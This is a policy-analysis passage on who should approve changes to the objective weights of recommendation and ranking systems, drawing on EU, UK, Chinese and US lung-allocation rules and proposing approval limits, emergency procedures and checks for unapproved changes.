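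Article 34 goes further, but only for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, they must assess the risks that their services, including their algorithms, pose to elections, fundamental rights and children, among other things. They must also do so before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the company decides whether a new function is critical, assesses it and may then launch it without prior approval. It must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, and an outside auditor checks its compliance every year. The European Commission can later ask for the documents and open an investigation, as it has with X. *Regulating high-reach AI*, a 2024 journal article, argues that the effect of the DSA's transparency rules therefore depends heavily on the bodies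 that oversee them.

It is also unclear when a new weight counts as a new function. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" would probably have qualified if the law had existed in 2018, but cutting the weight on angry reactions from 5 points to 1.5 probably would not have. The yearly assessment should cover the combined effect of many small edits, but by then that effect will have reached users for months.

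In China, the Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations, in force since March 2022, require companies to file details of their algorithms with the government if their services can influence public opinion or mobilize people. A company has ten working days after launching a service to file. The filing includes the type of algorithm, where the company uses it and the company's own assessment of it. The company must report changes to this information within ten working days. A new weight would apparently require an updated filing only if it made the existing one inaccurate.

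The same rules require companies to promote "mainstream values" and to display suitable content prominently on front pages and in trending search lists. The Chinese government can therefore influence what ranks highly without approving the weights themselves.

### Advance notice of Google's changes

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in search, which allowed the CMA to regulate Google's conduct. On June 17, 2026, it imposed a rule on how Google ranks unpaid search results, including those in its AI answers. Google has until December 17, 2026, to comply, according to the CMA's summary of the rule, *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

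The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to announce *material changes* in advance. There are two kinds, and the CMA's decision gives past changes that would probably have counted:

| Change | Example | Minimum public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Websites can act to avoid or reduce its effect | A policy against sites that hijack the browser's back button | 30 business days |
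| It may shift rankings significantly and Google can explain it, but websites can't respond in that way | The introduction of BERT, a language model that helps interpret searches | 15 business days |
| Minor everyday improvement | None given | None |
| Test on a small share of UK searches before the launch decision | None given | None |

Google doesn't have to publish any weights. In its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*, the CMA expects Google to state the objective of a change to its main ranking criteria, but not the signals it uses as proxies. If Google gave more weight to how recently a page was updated, it might announce that it wanted to show fresher results. It could leave out anything that would help people manipulate the rankings. It could also withhold commercial information whose release might significantly harm its business, but it would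 have to tell the CMA what it withheld and why.

Google must tell the CMA if at least 50 publishers give feedback on a material change within 30 business days of its full rollout. But the process is for unintended harm, and publishers can't use it to object to the purpose of the change. In its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA says it won't second-guess the policy objective either. The UK rule gives websites time to prepare and a way to report side effects, but Google still chooses the goal.

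The CMA originally proposed 30 business days for all material changes, and some publishers wanted three to six months for major ones. Google argued that delays would give users worse results and expose them to more spam and malware. It suggested the two categories, the shorter notice period for the second, and a threshold of 50 complaints. The CMA adopted all three with some adjustments but rejected other requests, such as a broader exemption for experiments. Google's arguments about delay are reasonable, but a regulator that learns how ranking works mostly from the company will often adopt rules close to the company's proposal.

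Some respondents also wanted the rule to cover the cumulative effect of updates. The final definition of a material change doesn't mention it, so a long series of everyday improvements could change the rankings a lot without any notice.

### How the US chose weights for donated lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for distributing donated organs in the US, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). Since March 9, 2023, it has ranked patients for each donated lung by a score of up to 100 points. The formula is a weighted sum like those that rank feeds, but anyone can read the weights. OPTN changed them in 2026:

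| Goal | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival for one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival for five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology that makes a match hard to find (blood type, immune sensitivity and height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Access for patients under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Access for people who once donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
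| Efficiency (distance between the hospitals) | 10 | 15 |

The old lung allocation rules sorted patients into categories by distance and other factors. A very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could lose out to a much healthier one 249 miles away. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) reports that when researchers translated those rules into a score for adult donors, distance had an implied weight of 81% and medical priority had 10%. Nobody had looked at the rules this way before. The new formula made the trade-off visible, so people could argue about it.

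OPTN's lung committee developed the weights in several steps:

1. It invited patients, medical staff and the public to compare pairs of goals and judge which mattered more. The 196 people who took part generally ranked children, survival and hard-to-match patients above efficiency.
2. It simulated four sets of weights, then six more. Researchers at MIT calculated how much each goal could gain at the expense of the others. They found, for example, that raising the weight on children above 30% brought no further benefit to them.
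3. It published a proposal and took comments from August 3 to September 30, 2021, through a website and at regional and committee meetings. It received 237 comments, and less than 1% of respondents opposed the plan.
4. It sent the proposal to OPTN's board of directors, which has the authority to adopt allocation policies, for its meeting on December 6, 2021.

The comparisons influenced the weights. The old medical score gave urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant, but most participants wanted the two to count equally, at about a quarter of the total each. In the simulations, this balance also saved the most lives of the six options in the second round. Some commenters objected that survival after a transplant should count less because doctors can predict it less accurately than survival without one. Milli and colleagues use the same reasoning to give noisy signals on a feed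 a lower weight. The committee considered the objection and kept the equal weights.

The 196 participants were volunteers, not a representative sample. Those from the organizations that recover and place organs valued efficiency more than the others did, so a different mix of participants would have led to different recommended weights.

The process was also slow. Developing the policy took about three years, and the launch came another 15 months after the board meeting. In early results reported by RT, a trade magazine for respiratory care, the most urgent 5% of patients were three times less likely to die while waiting than under the pre-2017 rules. Medical care also changed over those years, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement.

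### A weight of 5% that was really less than half a point

Patients with type O blood can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The new score was supposed to offset this disadvantage by giving blood type a weight of 5%, or up to 5 points. But a separate scale converted each blood type into points, and it gave type O patients 0.455 points. No other type got more, so blood type had less than a tenth of the influence that the published weight suggested.

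The simulations had predicted more transplants for type O patients, but their share of transplants fell in the first three months. OPTN's analysts then discovered that the simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors with incompatible blood types (OPTN, *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, 2023).

OPTN opened a special two-week comment period on August 24, 2023. The board approved a correction on September 22, and it took effect on September 27. The correction kept the 5% weight but changed the scale so that type O patients received the full 5 points. It took effect 34 days after public comment opened, but more than six months after the launch.

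Publishing the formula did not prevent the mistake. The points for each blood type were a problem only in combination with the supply of compatible donors, and the simulation got that part wrong. OPTN found the fault because it had planned to monitor the results. It could fix the fault quickly because everyone agreed on what the weight was for, whereas Facebook's staff had not agreed on the purpose of the weight for the angry-face reaction.

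### An emergency change to the lung weights

The organizations that place organs sometimes skip patients on the ranked list, for example when time is short to find a hospital that will accept the organ. They did this with about 15% of lungs in 2024. In October 2025 HRSA linked the rise in skipping to the new score, and OPTN's board asked the lung committee for changes.

One option was to give more weight to distance, so that fewer hospitals would appear near the top of each list. Two patients might differ only in their scores for urgency and efficiency, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Patient A scores 0.7 for urgency and patient B scores 0.5. B's hospital is closer, so B scores 0.8 for efficiency and A scores 0.4.

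| Efficiency weight | A's lead on urgency | B's lead on efficiency | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 × 25 = 5 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | A |
| 15% | 0.2 × 23.61 = 4.72 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 | B |

On November 17, twelve committee members recommended no change until OPTN had watched the trend longer, according to the minutes from OPTN (2025). The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose a weight of 15% with a new distance scale, and three abstained. In simulations, this option cut the typical travel distance by about 100 nautical miles and slightly increased deaths on the waiting list, though by less than the margin of error.

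Three days later, the board declared an emergency and voted 30 to 2 for the 15% weight. Its resolution postponed public comment until after the change and set the new weight to expire after 12 months unless the board made it permanent (OPTN board minutes, 2025). The new weights did not take effect until May 2026, and comments closed on July 3.

The board had a real problem to solve, because if staff skip the list for one lung in seven, the public's chosen weights don't fully determine who gets a transplant. HRSA also told the committee that skipping across all organs had affected about 90% of waiting patients. But the minutes of both meetings record that skipping was already declining, and for lungs it had nearly returned to its level before the new score. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation strongly opposed the change and noted that OPTN had not completed further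 simulations that the committee wanted (ISHLT, 2026). In a comment on the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha argued that a six-month delay was evidence that there had been no emergency. He also pointed out that the new weights reduced the points for type O patients again, from 5 to 4.72.

The critics have the better case on procedure, because OPTN had almost six months between the vote and the launch, enough time for a normal comment period. Still, the weights expire unless the board votes again to keep them, a requirement Facebook did not have for the points it introduced in 2018.

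### A food charity that let people vote through models

A national comment process would be excessive for a small organization. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a lighter process with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. The charity's staff decide which local organization should receive each food donation, and volunteers deliver it. Choosing a nearby organization saves the driver time, but one farther away may serve poorer people.

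Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff each built a model of their own views. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as travel time, poverty and how recently they had received food. Software learned a scoring rule from these choices, or participants could write one directly. When a new donation arrived, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients. The system combined the rankings with a *Borda count*, which gives an option more points the higher it ranks.

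The participants also had to decide how much each group's vote should count, and they gave the charity's staff the largest share. An invented example shows why this matters. There are three possible recipients, and a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0:

| Group | Ranking | Vote share in case 1 | Vote share in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A, C, B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
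| Recipient organizations | B, A, C | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Volunteers | B, C, A | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| **Winner** | | **A (1.25 to B's 1.00)** | **B (1.33 to A's 1.00)** |

Nobody changed their mind between the two cases. Letting people vote on a trade-off creates a new set of weights for how much each person's vote counts, and someone has to approve those too.

In a test on past donations, the combined model sent more food than the staff had to poorer areas with less access to groceries, without making the trips noticeably longer. Participants felt that their models represented them and that the process was fair. Building the models also helped staff notice inconsistencies in their own decisions. The study is encouraging, but it involved a small group of people who already cared about the charity. The operator of a feed with a billion users would have to choose whom to invite, and some of those invited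 would stand to gain money or votes from the result.

### Do feed controls give users any authority?

People disagree about what they want from a feed, so each user could simply set their own weights. That would avoid the need for a vote. In 2025 and 2026 several companies introduced controls that go some way toward this:

- TikTok expanded a set of sliders in June 2025 that show a user more or less of topics such as sports or food. That November it announced another slider for AI-generated videos.
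- In December 2025 Instagram began showing US users the topics it thought they liked in Reels, its short-video feed, and let them add or remove some.
- In February 2026 Threads, another Meta app, let users write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" to ask for more or less of something. The request affects their feed for three days.

These controls mostly adjust how much users see of each topic. If a user asks for less politics, the app may lower the scores of political posts, but it can still rank everything else by the company's weights on replies and viewing time. A user who is tired of arguments can remove one subject and then see arguments about another. The controls therefore give users less authority than the research tools that let people put weights on values.

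TikTok, Instagram and Threads launched these features without publishing figures on how much they change a feed, and evidence about older controls is discouraging. The Mozilla Foundation's *Does This Button Work?* (2022) studied the YouTube recommendations of 22,722 volunteers, comparing people whose clicks on a feedback button reached YouTube with a control group whose clicks did not. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%. YouTube has changed its system since, and the volunteers had chosen to install Mozilla's browser extension, so they probably cared more about their recommendations than most people do.

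Companies can also override a user's choice by restoring the default. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, as Freshfields notes. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had switched it off.

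Even a perfect user control would only address effects on the person who uses it. When Facebook's weights gave negative posts more reach, political parties changed what they wrote for everyone. A single user who turned those posts down would have seen fewer of them, but the parties would still have run the same election campaign.

### Speed, gaming and political pressure

The lung process suits a decision that almost has to be made collectively. There are too few lungs, every patient depends on the same list, and a formula can stay in place for years. X changed its penalty for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026. Two months of comments on each change, as the lung proposal had, would have taken eight months if held one after another. The public could more realistically comment on a feed's goal, or on how much of some harm is acceptable, and leave the individual weights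 to others.

Publishing weights also makes them easier to game. Patients can't change their blood type to earn points, although hospitals have some influence over measures such as how much oxygen a patient receives. Creators on a feed can respond much more easily. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, they can end every post with a provocative question. These efforts cancel out in the model by Milli and colleagues, but the model assumes that all creators are equally able to game the weights, when professional spammers have more practice at it than local newspapers.

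The UK rule is a sensible compromise on this and on trade secrets, because Google can publish the purpose of a change and keep the details to itself. But publishers have to trust the CMA to notice if the purpose and the details don't match, and Google only has to tell the CMA about what it withholds for business reasons.

Political pressure is the best reason not to let a government approve the weights on news or political posts. If Facebook had needed a government official's approval to give news quality extra weight in 2020, the official could have demanded a different definition of quality in return. Government control can lead to rules like China's on mainstream values. Company control doesn't remove politics either, because an owner can have strong political views, as Musk does.

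Regulators can avoid much of this danger by controlling procedure and not political content. They can require notice, records and equal treatment, and forbid a company to favor its advertisers, without deciding which opinions deserve more readers. By that standard, the CMA's refusal to second-guess Google's objectives is a useful limit on the regulator's power, though it will frustrate publishers who think an objective is wrong.

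HRSA pressured OPTN too, and largely got what it wanted. But the minutes show who wanted the change, that the expert committee advised against it, and how the board voted. X's users can see that the penalty for "not interested" went up, but not who at X asked for the increase or whether anyone objected.

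## Which changes need a person's sign-off, and whose?

Unless its own rules call for it, a company that runs a feed or a shop doesn't keep a record like OPTN's minutes or give a person the chance to refuse a new weight.

Advice from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes close to a rule on objective weights. According to *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, organizations that use AI on personal data should have clear criteria and lines of accountability for trade-offs, including a "robust, risk-based and independent approval process". They should also document their reasons to an auditable standard and review the trade-offs regularly. The ICO says senior managers can't leave these issues to data scientists or engineers.

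The ICO's examples are trade-offs such as accuracy against privacy, not replies against likes, and its advice doesn't specify who should approve them or how large a change must be to need approval. In *Governance and accountability in AI*, the ICO also expects senior management to sign off on the outcome of a *data protection impact assessment*. But a company completes that assessment before it starts using people's data, so this requirement doesn't establish who should approve a new weight months later. The limits and the table of approvers proposed below go further than the ICO does. They are inferences from documented incidents and rules in other industries, and no standards body has adopted them.

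### What makes a change important?

Software can easily check the size of an edit, but a small edit can reorder more posts than a large one. A size limit is still useful because it catches typing errors, such as 50 instead of 5, and lets a tuner make small corrections without a person's sign-off.

Airbnb has used the measured effect of a change instead. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) explains that its software flagged an experiment for review by the affected teams in any of three cases:

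- a metric fell by more than a set threshold;
- the result was too imprecise, for example because the standard error was more than 0.8 times the threshold;
- an especially sensitive metric, such as revenue, fell by a statistically significant amount, however small.

With a threshold of 0.5%, the standard error has to be below 0.4%. A 0.1% loss of revenue is under the threshold, but the software would still flag it if the standard error were 0.04%. This method involves teams that would lose from another team's success. It can't detect a harm that nobody measures. It also needs a live test, so some users experience the change before the software can flag it.

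A person should approve the addition or removal of any goal, however small its weight, because a test can estimate the effects of valuing something but can't show whether the company ought to value it. This rule should cover adding a factor to a reward, as YouTube's agents did, and moving any weight to or from zero. A reasonable exception is weights that software derives from an approved guardrail, as at YouTube, because the goal still applies even when its weight is zero.

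Loosening a guardrail may have no immediate effect. If a team raises the permitted rate of hidden posts from 1% to 2%, the weights stay the same, but the tuner can now choose weights that lead people to hide twice as many posts. A person should approve the new limit before anyone runs a test, not after a promising result has broken the old one. Spotify's *42 percent rolled back* likewise calls guardrails "commitments, not post-hoc rationalizations". Changing the definition of "hidden" or the baseline needs the same approval, since either change can loosen the limit even if the setting remains 1%. Tightening a guardrail can also do harm if the guardrail blocks a correction to protect engagement, as Zuckerberg's condition did in 2020.

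It also matters who is harmed if a change goes wrong. A team whose click rate falls has a strong reason to reverse the change. If the change instead harms the support desk, creators or people who don't use the service, the team may never notice. Colleagues can at least object, as they could at Airbnb, but outsiders have no one to represent them at the launch review unless the company appoints someone.

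Almost any weight looks reversible, because an engineer can restore the old number in minutes. The harm depends more on how long the new number stays live:

total harm = harm per day × days until someone notices and reverses the change

Changes whose effects appear slowly need more scrutiny beforehand, because they can do more harm before anyone notices. Suppose two changes each cost users $10,000 a day. Users lose about $400 if an hourly check catches the first, but may lose $900,000 if only a quarterly survey can reveal the second. Some of the harm may also be permanent. Zillow could lower its bids for houses at any time, but that couldn't undo the purchases it had already made.

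Changing a tuner's permissions should get stricter review than changing a single weight, because it authorizes future changes that nobody has seen yet. These permissions include which weights the tuner may change, their ranges, and the tuner's goal and step size. If the tuner is an LLM agent, they also include whether it may start live tests or rewrite its own instructions.

Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 already requires financial firms in the EU to control access to their IT systems in this way. They must give users only the access they need, make it possible to identify who did what, and review access rights at least once a year, or every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. A feed operator could apply the same rules to a tuner by giving it its own account that can edit only the listed weights. Even then, a system like Meta's CORAL, which acts every three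 days, would make about 60 rounds of changes between six-monthly reviews.

### A limit on total movement

Suppose a company lets a tuner change a reply weight by up to 5% a day without approval. The weight starts at 5, and the tuner raises it by 2% every day:

| Day | Reply weight | Change since the day before | Change since the last sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.10 | 2% | 2% |
| 9 | 5.98 | 2% | 20% |
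| 10 | 6.09 | 2% | 22% |
| 30 | 9.06 | 2% | 81% |

Every step is well within the 5% limit, but after a month the weight is 81% higher than the one a person approved. The company therefore needs a second limit, on the total change since the last sign-off. If that limit is 20%, the tuner has to stop on day 10 and request a new sign-off.

For a single weight, the second limit is an approved range around the last approved value. With several weights, separate ranges aren't enough, because in a plain weighted sum only the ratios between weights matter. If the tuner raises the reply weight from 5 to 5.5 and lowers the like weight from 1 to 0.9, each moves by 10%, but a reply goes from counting 5 times as much as a like to 6.1 times as much, an increase of 22%.

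To catch this, the software can divide each current weight by its last approved value and then calculate

total movement = largest result ÷ smallest result

In the example this is 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.22, so the change would need a new sign-off under a limit of 1.2. The measure equals the largest change in the ratio between any two weights. If someone multiplies every weight by ten, the measure correctly stays at 1. If a weight falls to zero, the formula divides by zero, and the software should treat this as a removed goal. A weight that changes from positive to negative needs a separate check.

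The 20% limit is only an example. A company should choose a limit within the range it has tested, and a narrower one if small changes reorder many items. It can check for reordering by ranking the same recorded requests with the approved weights and with the proposed ones.

Only a sign-off should reset the starting point, since otherwise each retuning could move the weight another 20% without one. Frequent sign-offs can also add up, and an approver who accepts a 20% increase every month will have nearly tripled the weight after six months. The approver should therefore also see how far the weight has moved since it was first approved for its current purpose, much as the FDA recommends comparing a new version of a device with the original.

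### How many changes can people review?

Business staff at Tencent made about 920 weight changes in 30 days on one page of a payment product, according to *RecSys Factory*. The weights apply to individual items on the page, not to goals, and each has to stay within approved bounds. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on every change, the work would take

920 × 10 minutes = 153 hours a month

or about five hours a day, weekends included. Tencent's engineers put the usual oversight of a whole recommendation business at 40 to 80 hours a month.

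Better tools would shorten reviews. Before a change, Tencent's staff can use software to recalculate that day's choices with the new weight. The result usually takes about three seconds and includes the expected change in revenue and the items that would no longer be shown. If this cut each review to one minute, total review time would fall to 15 hours a month.

Fast reviews can become automatic, however. If one change in 100 is harmful, a reviewer who handles 31 a day will see a harmful one about every three days and approve roughly 100 good ones in between, so it would be easy to stop reading closely. A company can watch for this by tracking how often reviewers refuse changes. At Airbnb, people stopped about five of the 25 experiments that the software flagged each month. Even at two hours each, reviewing those 25 would take 50 hours a month, a third of the time needed to spend ten minutes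 on every Tencent change.

Requiring sign-off only when a weight's total movement passes a limit could reduce the work much further. Suppose the limit is 20% from the approved value, staff spread the 920 changes evenly over the page's 46 candidate items, 20 for each, and every change moves a weight up or down by 2% at random. About one weight in 20 would pass the limit at some point in the month, so a person would review two or three cases instead of 920. A weight that rose every time would reach the reviewer at its tenth change.

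Real changes may be much larger. An example in Tencent's paper has a user asking about raising a weight from 0.45 to 0.80, and that 78% increase would need review immediately. A limit on the ratio between any two of the 46 weights would also trigger far more often, because some pair will nearly always have moved in opposite directions. The ratio limit works better for a formula with only a few goals.

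### Does outside approval make changes safer?

The best-known evidence against heavy review comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google Cloud research team that studies how organizations build and release software. Its *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to work in a low-performing group if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that this approval reduced the share of changes that failed. It also found support for the idea that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often, which makes each release riskier.

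Batching weight changes could cause the same problem. A team that waits two weeks for approval may submit five changes together, and the reviewer then can't tell which one caused a loss.

But the survey doesn't show that outside approval causes poor performance, because DORA questioned people at a single point in time and analyzed correlations. Poor performance may instead lead to outside approval, since DORA itself observes that organizations with frequent failures often respond by adding approvals. The sample also probably contains many people who already favored DORA's methods, because the team recruited through email lists and social media and asked respondents to pass the survey on.

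DORA grouped respondents by performance, which it measured by how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly they restored service and how many changes failed. An extra approval step takes time, so it can worsen the first two measures even if every approval is wise.

DORA's failure measure is too narrow for changes to objective weights. *Survey Questions* asked what percentage of changes degraded the service and then needed a fix, such as a rollback. Facebook's weight on angry reactions would probably not have counted in 2018, because the site kept working and nobody reversed the change. The answers also came in broad bands, the lowest being 0–15%, so an organization that cut its failures from 14% of changes to 2% would have given the same answer both times.

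Critics also object to DORA's use of surveys. HackerNoon's *Bye Bye DORA Flaws of the State of DevOps Reports* complains that the surveys are subjective, that DORA runs them itself, and that it doesn't publish the raw data. DZone's *More Harm Than Good?* cites a finding by the polling company Survation that software engineers often rate themselves too highly.

*The New Change Management*, by the research firm Forrester, found that effective change management correlates strongly with availability, the share of time that services are up. Sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or failure rates. These findings are also correlational, but they fit DORA's results better than they seem to, since both suggest that a company gains little by treating every change alike.

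DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises teams to have a colleague review each change, use automatic tests, and pick out risky changes for extra scrutiny. It recommends that boards still weigh in on business decisions that involve a trade-off and need higher-level sign-off, such as weighing speed to market against business risk. Setting a new objective weight often involves such a trade-off, so DORA's advice supports automatic approval of small retunings but not of a new goal.

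### Who should approve?

The person who proposes a change usually understands it best and should explain it to the approver. But people see their own gains more easily than other people's losses. Suppose an ad team can raise revenue by $50,000 a week by doubling the weight on ad clicks, but the extra complaints cost the support department $70,000 a week. The company loses $20,000 a week, while the team's figures show only the gain. If the team's bonuses also depend on ad revenue, it has a reason not to look for the missing cost.

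DORA considers a review by someone on the same team enough to separate duties. A teammate may well spot a misplaced decimal point, but has the same target as the person making the change, and perhaps the same bonus. If a change benefits the team but harms others, someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the metric therefore also has to sign off.

EU financial firms must already ensure that the functions that approve IT changes are independent of those that request and implement them. Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024) reproduces the regulation's introduction, which gives preventing conflicts of interest as one reason. The rule covers all changes to software and systems, whatever their size. If it were applied literally to a feed, a person would have to approve every step a tuner takes. A feed operator would do better to have an independent person approve the tuner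 and its range.

Independent reviewers may refuse changes too often, because they may be blamed for a harmful launch but lose nothing when they delay a good one. Requiring them to decide by a deadline and give written reasons would limit this. If the reviewer and the product owner still disagree, an executive who is responsible for both the gains and the harm should decide. The company's owner can overrule everyone, but would have to do so on the record.

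Some companies may want a separate rule for changes made with AI. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported on an email from Amazon executive Dave Treadwell describing new safeguards after a series of outages. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes a briefing that linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes, among other causes. Junior and mid-level engineers would reportedly need a senior engineer's sign-off for such changes.

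Amazon denied having this requirement, Rogelberg reported in *'Proceed with caution'* (2026). The company said that only one of the incidents it had discussed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) also reported that Amazon disputed the new review process. It is therefore unclear whether the rule ever existed.

Such a rule would make some sense for code, since DORA's 2025 research found that AI helps teams deliver more but often makes their software less stable (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). It would not suit objective weights, because doubling the weight on replies has the same effect whether an agent or a product manager does it. A senior engineer can check that the code works but may have no authority to decide how much a reply should count. AI matters mainly because it produces more changes, which makes automatic limits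 more important.

The following table matches changes to approvers. If a change fits more than one row, the lowest matching row applies.

| Change | Who approves | What the approver should see |
|---|---|---|
| A move within the step limit, the approved range and the limit on total movement | Software, under limits that a person has signed | Nothing at the time; a regular summary |
| A larger move whose costs fall on the product's own results | The product owner, or another manager if the owner proposed it | Total movement since the last sign-off, and a preview of the effect |
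| A new or removed goal, a changed guardrail, wider permissions for the tuner, or a likely cost to other teams, users or outsiders | The product owner and an independent reviewer | Results for each affected group, the number of alternatives tried, and harms that the test couldn't measure |
| A new north-star metric, serious harm that is hard to undo, or a dispute between owner and reviewer | A senior executive responsible for both the gains and the harm | The reviewer's written opinion and the case for the change |
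| A change that a law or agreement reserves for others | An outside body, after approval inside the company | Whatever that body requires |

If an LLM agent proposes a change, the person who started the agent or set its task should count as the proposer. Otherwise an engineer could ask an agent for a new weight and then approve it as an independent reviewer.

An outside body will seldom sign off on changes, because an ordinary feed or online shop has no counterpart to the FDA or OPTN's board. A company can still ask outsiders for advice or give them notice, as Google must for some search changes in the UK. Neither counts as sign-off, because those outsiders can't block the change.

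### Emergency changes

A company sometimes has to act before the right approver is available. Qiu, Teng and colleagues describe Airbnb's platform for changing settings in *Safeguarding Dynamic Configuration Changes at Scale*. People normally review and approve a change before it goes to a small part of the system and then gradually to the rest. In an emergency, staff can skip the normal release process, but the platform keeps a record for later review. The EU's rules for financial firms also allow emergency changes, provided that the firm documents, reassesses and approves them afterwards.

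The EU rule on emergency changes doesn't set an expiry date, but one would be valuable. If an emergency weight stays in place until someone removes it, a forgotten change can last for months. If it ends automatically, someone has to remember only when there is a reason to keep it. A workable rule for objective weights might be:

1. Anyone on duty may restore the last approved weights at once.
2. Any other emergency change needs two people on duty, a written reason and a condition for ending it.
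3. The change expires after 72 hours, and the last approved weights return.
4. The usual approver for that type of change reviews it before then, and only that approver can extend it.

Restoring old weights is easier to justify because somebody has already approved them, though a rollback can also go wrong, as Knight Capital's did.

Suppose false claims spread on a Friday night after an election, and the staff on duty double the weight on news quality. Without a review, the change would end on Monday night, perhaps while votes were still being counted. On Sunday night, the software should warn the approver, who could then extend the change until officials certify the result.

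The 72-hour limit is a judgment call, and a company with staff available all weekend could choose 24 hours. The limit should be no longer than a normal approval takes.

Staff may use the emergency route because it is quicker. DORA recommends making ordinary approval fast enough for emergencies too. A company could also count how many weight changes take the emergency route each month. If 30 of 100 do, the normal process is probably too slow, or people are avoiding it.

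### Three changes, three approvers

A tuner raises a feed's reply weight from 5 to 5.1. The company allows steps of up to 5% and a total movement of 20% without a new sign-off, and the other weights haven't moved since the last one. The software applies the change and records it. If the tuner raises the weight by 2% every day, the tenth step would exceed the total limit, so the software holds the weight at 5.98 and alerts the product owner. The owner can approve a higher weight, but should first ask why the tuner keeps raising it. Perhaps users have come to value replies more, or perhaps the feed is showing more posts that provoke them into replying.

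Next, an LLM agent proposes to change the weight on finishing a video from 0 to 0.3, which gives the feed a new goal. A live test shows 0.4% more viewing time and no increase in hidden posts, but people who post only text lose 3% of their audience. The product owner and an independent reviewer must both approve the change. The reviewer asks how many other versions the agent tried and whether the gain appeared again in a new test. Because creators will respond only after the full launch, the owner and reviewer might approve the weight for three months and then decide again with the new evidence.

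Finally, a shop's pricing team wants to stop treating each sale as worth an extra 20. As in the earlier pricing example, this raises the price from 50 to 60 and the profit by 100, but leaves customers 450 worse off. The change removes a goal and puts the cost on customers, so at least the product owner and an independent reviewer must approve it. If the product sells in large numbers, the total harm could be serious and refunds would be difficult, so a senior executive decides. No law requires an outside body to approve the change. The executive may still decide that the shop needs the profit, but the record will show the customers' loss of 450 next to the gain of 100, along with the name of the person who accepted both.

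## How can an unapproved change be detected?

An approval rule does little good if nobody notices violations. xAI had a review process in May 2025, but users noticed Grok's strange replies before the company disclosed the edit that caused them. A company can catch many unapproved changes within minutes by comparing its approval records with its settings and logs. Outsiders see only what the system shows them, so they can sometimes establish that a feed changed but can rarely establish why it changed.

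### From the approval record to the live score

An approved weight exists in three places: the record of the decision, the settings file, and the servers that rank posts. Software can check that all three agree. The following procedure is a proposal that applies ordinary software security to weights:

1. When an approver accepts a reply weight of 5, software saves the number, the approver's name and the date. It also adds a *digital signature* to the settings file, a code that stops matching if anyone later alters the file.
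2. Each server checks the signature before loading the file and rejects a file without a valid one.
3. For a sample of requests, each server logs the weights it used.
4. Every few minutes, a separate program compares the record, the file and the logs. If they differ, it alerts someone outside the product team.

The pattern of the mismatch suggests where to look:

| Approved | In the settings | Used live | Likely explanation |
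|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Nobody has changed this weight |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | Someone edited the setting without sign-off and got past the signature check |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | Someone edited the setting, but the servers rejected it or haven't loaded it |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | Other code overrides the setting, or a server is running an old version |

The people who propose changes must not have the signing key, or they could approve their own changes. If a tuner controls the weight, the record holds the approved range and the limit on total movement, and the program checks each logged value against both.

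The signature should also cover the code that uses the weights. Comparing settings alone would have missed Knight Capital's fault, because a correctly set flag triggered a different function in old code on one server.

### One item at a sixty-seventh of its weight

*RecSys Factory* describes an AI agent that helps business staff at Tencent plan weight changes for a payment page, where they make about 920 a month. The agent reads a daily record of scores and predictions, and divides an item's score by its predicted click rate to find the weight that the live system actually applied. Tencent found a mismatch this way that comparing approvals with settings would not have caught.

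Suppose an item has a configured weight of 0.45 and a predicted click rate of 2%. Its score should be 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009. If the record shows a score of 0.000134, the effective weight is

0.000134 ÷ 0.02 = 0.0067

or 1/67 of the configured weight. These figures are invented, but Tencent found one item with a gap of that size. A separate system that enforces quotas and rate limits had changed the weight on its way to the live page.

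This could happen without anyone breaking a rule, because the approved bounds applied to the configured weight. A check of the settings would presumably have passed. An employee who raised the configured weight from 0.45 to 0.80 would have expected the item to appear much more often, but if the ratio of effective to configured weight stayed the same, the effective weight would have risen only from 0.0067 to 0.012.

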